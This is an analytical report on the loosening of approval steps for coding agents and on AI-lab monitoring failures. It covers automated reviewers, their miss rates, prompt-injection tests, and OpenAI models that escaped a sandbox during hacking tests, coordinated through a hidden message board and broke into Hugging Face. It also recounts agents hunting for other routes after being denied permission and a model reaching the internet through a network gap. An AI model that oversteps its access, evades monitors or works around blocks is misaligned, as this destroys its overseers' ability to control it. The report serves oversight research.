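The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing they valued was at risk. An engineer protecting her employer's database might read more carefully, although months of harmless prompts might also have made her less careful. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the approval step it replaces, and it used the results to support making the product the default. In its account of the study, Anthropic also did not report how often the reviewer blocked safe commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. But in an engineering post from March 2026, Anthropic had put that rate at about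 0.4% in real traffic, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The comparison was observational, so the people who used manual approval may have had different habits or riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

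Despite these reservations, the gap in the tester study is too wide to dismiss. If real engineers caught three times as much as the testers did, they would still catch less than half of what the reviewer caught.

Anthropic also reports that users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people can still refuse an agent. Users often reject a plan just because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger, but it does suggest that they read plans. A plan concerns the result the user cares about and may well need changing, whereas permission prompts arrive by the dozen or the hundred each day and are nearly always fine.

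### Losing the skill to check

An engineer who does read every request still has to know enough to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation wears this knowledge away. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation takes over the routine part of a job and leaves a person to supervise it and step in when it fails.
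2. The person gets less practice at the work, so her skills fade.
3. She also loses track of the state of the system, because she is no longer the one acting on it.
4. The failures that remain are rare, and handling them takes skill and close familiarity with the system.
5. She therefore has to step in at the moments for which she is least prepared, and the more the automation can do, the less prepared she is.

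The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a job of this kind.

Early evidence on programmers fits the second step. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Engineers who already know the material may keep their skills for longer, but even experts may stop practising. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

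Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim: "Oversight degrades the overseer." A user of an AI agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. She grows tired of approving requests during a single session, and she loses skill over months.

They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. A tired user approves a request because the explanation sounds fluent. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the next model on it. This training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even shallower. The loop can occur without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as evidence that somebody has checked the work.

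Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a potential one, and nobody has yet shown that it occurs. Their evidence on lost skills comes largely from people who use AI to write or program, and from users' own reports of fading attention. This is better evidence that relying on AI weakens the skills needed for oversight than that overseeing AI is enough to weaken them. The distinction may not matter much for an engineer who delegates the work to AI and approves the results, because that engineer is both relying on AI and overseeing it.

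Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan of many steps. The older experiments support their doubts, since neither practice nor expertise removed complacency.

### Keeping the check alive

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to design for the overseer's attention as seriously as they design for the agent's abilities. Their proposals fall into six groups:

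- Strategic friction: the user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- Decision design: the agent asks only about actions that need human judgement, and presents related work as one batch.
- Behavioural monitoring: the company plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watches for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant.
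- Training and exercises: people regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Workload and scheduling: reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long supervision jobs in shifts.
- Role design: the person who approves a piece of work does not benefit from its approval, and the company drops targets that reward volume over scrutiny.

Decision design looks the most promising. It would turn many small prompts into something closer to the plans that users already read. This would require the least effort from users because it would interrupt them less often, and it fits Beautement and colleagues' finding that employees have limited patience for security procedures.

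Planting errors has a weaker record as a way to help reviewers catch more real ones. Inserted test cases did no better than double screening for mammograms. Bursts of common targets did help, but they also increased false alarms. Planted errors are more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a planted error, and a company that ran the same test on its own engineers would learn what share of harmful requests they catch at the approval step.

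Role design may work where training fails, because it changes what people gain from checking. In 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The software company that He and colleagues studied did nearly the opposite when it told its engineers to double their output.

All of these measures cost money or reduce goodwill. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and they concede that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. A developer that adds friction to protect its users' judgement may lose some users to a rival that doesn't.

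### What a worn-out check is worth

Suppose one request in 100,000 from the online shop's agent is harmful and would cost $100,000. If the engineer refuses 17% of harmful requests in the morning, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, each prompt prevents an average loss of $0.17. If her refusal rate falls to 5% by the afternoon, each prompt prevents only $0.05, and an interruption that costs $0.10 is no longer worth it, even though the model and the possible damage are the same. Clicking without reading is a little quicker, but it barely lowers the cost of an interruption if most of that cost comes from the agent waiting and the engineer losing her place in other work.

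A better model can lower the prompt's benefit in two ways. If harmful requests become ten times rarer and the engineer's refusal rate falls from 17% to 5%, the prompt prevents one thirty-fourth of the loss it used to prevent. The factor of 10 from the model's improvement is a real gain in safety, but the other factor of 3.4 comes from the engineer's lapse in attention, which makes the shop less safe. A manager who compares the prompt's cost with the loss it now prevents sees only the combined figure and may credit the model with all of it.

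Removing the prompt at that point does little immediate harm, because it was stopping very little. The following months will probably look much like the previous ones, and the manager will take this as confirmation that the prompt was unnecessary. But the check had weakened before the prompt was removed, so comparing the two periods cannot show what a working check would have caught.

Part of the case for removing the approval step therefore comes from how the company ran it. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command, which is very likely to make people stop paying attention. The tester study is a good reason to ask people less often, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would catch if they saw three requests a day, all for actions that could do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes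 changes to live systems.

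## How have approval steps for coding agents been loosened since 2025?

Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before almost every change. On Anthropic's individual and team plans, software now answers most of those requests by default. Users first loosened the approval steps by writing exceptions and switching the prompts off. In 2026, developers added automated reviewers, which they present as safer than prompts that nobody reads. The developers have good evidence that the reviewers are safer than a tired user, the comparison they chose, but much less evidence that the reviewers are safer than alternatives they didn't test.

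### Users went first

In 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that let the agent work within set boundaries without asking for permission. This reduced approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Unlike the prompts it replaced, the sandbox doesn't depend on a person paying attention.

Many users turned approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from the months before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

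Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less impressed by the figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). So people were watching the work, but mostly to get the task done. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

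The study can't show that experience itself makes people loosen the approval step. It covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the shift may only reflect people eventually changing their settings to suit their preferences.

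Better models don't seem to fully explain the loosening. Between October 2025 and January 2026, coding agents' longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if users were responding to new evidence of reliability. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived.

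Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule letting shell commands run without an approval prompt, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Rules written by 5% allowed any shell command, and those written by another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't say whether those are percentages of all active users, which would mean almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerously broad one, or only of those with a rule, which would mean about a quarter of active users did. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in bypass mode.

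*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python" without asking for approval. One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

Users rarely rejected the approval prompts that remained after these changes. In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts; in August, it reported 97%. The rise could mean that Claude was making better requests or that people were reading them less.

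### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and the blog gu-log (2026) was summarising its design by 26 March. It was meant to fill the gap between asking about everything and asking about nothing. An action passes through these steps:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead without review, and so do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows anything in Python.
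2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later and undo them.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
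5. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available to approve actions, it stops.

The classifier works from more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and skipping review on shared systems. It also decides whether the user authorised the action, and Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The engineer at the online shop had asked only for a bug fix. Auto mode is designed to block both the search for other credentials and the second deployment command, which included the flag that skips the check. With manual approval,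 she would have had to notice that flag herself.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and text that an attacker has planted in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly. But without that output, the classifier sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

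Anthropic's second check reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions tested, all of which Claude had attempted in real sessions. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Any user would notice the drop in wrongful blocks, but hardly anyone would notice the extra misses, because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic may well have chosen correctly, since frequent wrongful blocks would drive people back to bypass mode. But the choice shows that visible inconvenience affects how strict an automated reviewer is, just as it affects whether people put up with prompts.

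The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on about nine misses out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### From option to default

In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. The company wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

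Five months later, on 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Large organisations and customers who pay for direct access to the models still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default as well. It also stopped charging subscribers for the computation the classifier uses, which removed one visible cost of the safeguard. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans, so it now reaches people who have never used a command line.

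When auto mode became the default, users who had never chosen a mode moved to it and received a notice. Those who had chosen another default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore moved people who were still approving actions by hand, including any who did so carefully, while people who had set bypass mode as their default could stay there. Yet Anthropic had built auto mode for bypass users, who would gain the most protection from it.

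### Codex keeps the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks permission when it needs to do something outside, so the reviewer has fewer decisions to make. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
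| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Codex found a safer way after a denial | 4 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, a person had to review three requests instead of the 720 they would have reviewed under manual approval. The sandbox had already handled about 93% of the actions without anyone having to judge them, which is a reason to keep a sandbox even when the reviewer works well.

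OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the settings, since Auto-review doesn't open the network or let Codex write to more folders. But approved actions run outside the sandbox, so the agent's freedom depends on who approves them. If the reviewer approves something an attentive engineer would have refused, the agent has more freedom even though the settings are the same. OpenAI explains in its account of how it runs Codex internally that the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if it judges that the user has sufficiently authorised them.

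OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that its own users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. But Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that some users approve commands out of fatigue or without understanding them, and a reviewer that repeated those users' mistakes would still have scored well on this test.

OpenAI also reports that its adversarial testing found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. It doesn't offer the reviewer as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

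### What the tests found

Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions their reviewers miss. The figures come from different sets of test actions, so they can't be used to rank the two products.

| Test | Reviewer | Who tested it | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Claude Code | Anthropic | 5.7% |
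| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Claude Code | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
| Invented overeager actions | Codex | OpenAI | 9.7% |
| Invented prompt injections, three categories | Codex | OpenAI | 0.7% |
| Invented prompt injections, all categories | Codex | OpenAI | 9.8% |

The last figure is higher because it includes deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says that the reviewer allowed most of those cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

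Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was real. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

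Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is closer to everyday work. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

But these are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged each kind. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, a million manual sessions would contain 63 with serious harm and a million auto-mode sessions would contain 72, which reverses the result. Auto-mode sessions might well be flagged more often, because they tend to run longer and include more actions. But they also get more work done, so a fair comparison would need the harm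 per action or per completed task.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Because the models resisted nearly every attack themselves, the test provides a lot of evidence about their trained trustworthiness but very little about the reviewer's effectiveness.

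The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about safeguards because that model resisted fewer attacks. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, though the sandbox may account for part of the reduction. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

The evidence from deployers is less formal. Gusto, a business software company, found that about 10% of its session records since mid-May included a denial by the classifier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but false alarms could produce the same number. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Someone at Gusto would have to read the denials to find out whether the classifier is useful.

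### A loosening or a better safeguard?

Whether auto mode loosens approval depends on what the user did before. It is stricter than bypass mode, and probably stricter than clicking through prompts without reading them, since the reviewer far outperformed Anthropic's paid testers. It may be looser than reading each request.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 25 of every 100 sessions run in bypass mode, as Anthropic found, 65 belong to people who catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, and 10 belong to careful readers who catch 95%. (The 65, the 10 and the 95% are invented.) Together, these groups would catch about 18% of dangerous actions. Switching everyone to a reviewer that catches 83% would be far better overall, even though the share missed in the careful readers' sessions would rise from 5% to 17%. The switch would do more harm than good only if those sessions held more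 than about 86% of the possible losses. That is unlikely across all users, but quite possible within one company, where the careful people may be careful because they run the payment system.

The gain could also shrink if agents do more work. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. But the testers let through 86% of dangerous commands, while the reviewer misses between 11% and 17%, depending on the test. Agents would have to attempt five to eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through. The extra work alone is unlikely to cause that, although wider access could increase the damage each action does.

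The best argument that auto mode is a loosening is that Anthropic compared the reviewer with people clicking through prompts and with no protection at all, but not with a strict sandbox and a person who sees only the few requests that matter. Anthropic objects that sandboxes need configuring for each new capability and that network access breaks the isolation. These are real drawbacks, but OpenAI's snapshot suggests that a sandbox can accommodate most of a coding agent's work. The 720 requests that remained would still be far too many for a person to check, so the most promising arrangement may combine a sandbox for routine work, a reviewer at its boundary, and a person for the actions that could do the most damage.

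Some of the customers Anthropic showcases still use manual approval for certain actions. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright. One of them, Kai Zhou, runs several agents at once in auto mode but returns to manual approval before Claude sends out a code review on his behalf. Because Anthropic chose these customers, they are weak evidence of what typical users do, but they show that people can use auto mode without giving up manual approval everywhere.

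Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the change. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, and that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newest models running for hours. The 25% figure is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because those users chose it and may already have been more productive engineers. But an effect even half that size would give Anthropic good reason to want people to stop approving each action, regardless of the safety test results.

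Anthropic also ran or commissioned all of those tests, and OpenAI tested its own reviewer. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and OpenAI disclosed that people had misled its reviewer, but each company still chose the comparisons and decided which figures to report. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, raised this problem about Amazon in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). She said that when one company supplies both the agent and the controls on it, customers need their own ways to test whether the controls work.

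The same interests affect the policy debate. In its February study, Anthropic argued that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on tired users supports this, but it doesn't show that approval steps are useless, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they are.

### Amazon argues against approvals, then adds them

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has argued against asking people to approve an agent's actions over and over. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said they will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and soon a poor one. He compared them to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency.

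Brandwine relates this to normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because no disaster has followed. The idea fits an engineer who stops reading prompts, but it could equally describe a company that removes the prompts because nothing has gone wrong. Brandwine's argument therefore only works if something better replaces the prompts.

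Under Amazon's replacement, whoever deploys an agent remains accountable for what it does, and each agent has its own identity in the logs. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine concedes that none of this is foolproof and that Amazon is weighing the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind".

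Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, still recommends that agents pause for human approval, but only before high-risk operations. Its customer guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping and that reviewing none leaves agents without limits. Amazon also has a commercial interest in this argument. In December 2026, an AWS vice-president repeated the point about review fatigue while promoting Greenlight, a new service that uses mathematical logic to keep agents within set rules, according to Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in*.

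A 13-hour interruption to one AWS system in December 2025 shows why limits on access matter. According to four people familiar with it, cited in a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarised, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

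Amazon publicly disputed this. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

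These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. If Kiro asks by default and still deleted the environment, either somebody had configured it not to ask or somebody approved the deletion. Either way, the approval step failed to prevent the damage, and a role with narrower permissions could have prevented it even if the engineer approved the deletion. But Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the problem leaves out how the agent chose its solution. Brandwine himself describes agents that fixate on a destructive approach, such as deleting and recreating a database they were asked to upgrade. He says that when they are told they lack permission, they look for another way to do the same thing.

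Afterwards, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It describes these as additional, and nothing in its account suggests it was restoring a review it had dropped.

In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on the Financial Times. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page.

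Amazon added human approval in the same year that one of its security leaders explained why human approval fails. Both positions can hold if the senior engineers see a manageable number of substantial changes, which resemble the plans that Claude's users often reject more than the prompts they almost always approve. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* doubts that Amazon has enough people to do this, since peer review relies on the kind of staff it has been laying off by the thousands. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review had already declined because there were too few reviewers.

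## Did AI laboratories weaken their own monitoring and sandboxing to save time?

Customers can usually see when a developer changes the approval steps in a coding agent, but they can't see the safeguards it applies to its own unreleased models. Those safeguards failed badly at OpenAI in July 2026, when models it was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nothing in OpenAI's detailed public account of the incident suggests that anyone switched off a working safeguard to save time. But OpenAI had not extended its best monitoring to these tests, and its staff let the tests continue or restarted them after three warnings. Pressure for speed may explain some of those decisions, but OpenAI has said little about why its staff made them.

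### What protected the tests

The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests without the classifiers that block hacking in its products. With the classifiers on, the company would learn little about how well a model can hack, which it needs to know to choose safeguards before a release. Leaving them off was therefore a reasonable way to measure capability and isn't evidence of complacency.

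The same reasoning doesn't apply to monitoring, because software that reads a model's actions and alerts staff doesn't stop the model from attempting the task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in many of its frontier training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these tests. OpenAI now requires them for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it evidently considers monitoring compatible with measuring capability.

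In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The hacking tests arguably fit that description. OpenAI let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow, and the longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. The tests included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among them.

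OpenAI also later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests when run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. By the break-even rule, OpenAI therefore had the strongest reason to monitor the stripped-down version it was testing.

OpenAI kept the sandbox on during the hacking tests. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility", given its understanding of the threat at the time. Allowing some access of this kind was defensible, because an agent that can't install software can't do much of the work that researchers want to teach it or measure. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from this environment. Its researchers can apparently manage without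 it, though the company hasn't said how much time or useful work they lose.

### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognise the problem before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run need not stop |
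| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes in place | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs and investigated |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

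Agents created the message board during training runs in May by leaving notes for one another in the package service. In many of these runs, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. The company doesn't say how its internal team noticed what was happening, whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping a run. It concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the breach.

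By 27 June, a security tool had raised an alert and responders had identified the evaluation responsible. They also found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. The responders seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. The agents kept that control until 4 July, when their activity overloaded the service and it failed.

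OpenAI also writes that the leaders of its outage response did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating. Yet responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier. This information hadn't reached the people deciding how serious the July compromise was.

Cyber evaluations resumed two days after responders discovered that compromise. By then OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported the flaw to the service's developer. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

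OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The version it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with hindsight. An alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, an alert reached people who understood much of what was happening, and the run continued. A company measuring what share of harmful actions its monitoring stops shouldn't count alerts that nobody acts on.

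### What OpenAI tightened in August

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the breach. It also paused much of its other frontier research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

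OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all the training runs and other uses of its models that involved tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure environments, so that this research would lose less time than other work.

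OpenAI also made these changes because it had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level at which its own rules call for the strictest protections. That evidence would have been a reason to tighten safeguards even without a breach, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have changed because of the breach alone.

OpenAI caught problems earlier with another internal model, which it used for long, open-ended tasks such as mathematical research. IT Brief UK reports that this model would keep probing its environment after hitting a restriction, whereas earlier systems had tended to stop. OpenAI found the failures while monitoring a limited internal rollout. It halted access, studied the incidents and added new evaluations based on them. It then trained the model to behave better over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its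 monitoring before restoring restricted use.

Pausing one model in limited use disrupts work much less than pausing a large part of a research programme, so even a company that cares only about speed has a commercial reason to monitor a new model from the start. But the avoided disruption is as hard to see as a safeguard's other benefits.

### Flagged in 15 minutes, stopped in two and a half hours

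The new arrangements failed in part on 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted. A research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches didn't help, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The 20 September date comes from OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September instead.

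This time, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the run didn't stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They did so about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

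Under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, staff have 30 minutes to disprove its most severe alerts, but the September run continued for about five times that long. It isn't clear whether OpenAI classed this alert as one of the most severe. If it did, the rule failed the first time outsiders could see it tested. Otherwise, the rule did not apply even though a model had reached the internet from an environment built to prevent that.

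OpenAI's safety case for this training had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its training was already penalising this behaviour correctly. The model did it anyway, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the penalty in place of a network boundary. The company decided not to resume training that model.

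OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. The chatbot exchange had done no known damage. Exame puts the pause at 11 days, from the incident to 1 October. Some of the other work may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI's report indicates that the company decided on the wider pause some time after stopping the first run.

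### Back to training, without the internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It had removed live internet access for frontier models during training and built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can still learn to search, browse and use applications. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI says that neither training nor most testing needs the internet. If so, earlier access to the live web was partly a convenience, although researchers needed it until the offline replacement was built.

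The "offline" environment was still physically connected to some services, because OpenAI's staff need metrics, logging and authentication to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack its own containment. Business Standard reports that the models found vulnerabilities in almost every connected service, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

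OpenAI also said that these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would notice. If the best routes out are ones the monitors would notice, containment depends partly on how quickly somebody responds to an alert, which took two and a half hours in September. OpenAI has added blocks at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the September access. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said they had not verified its fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

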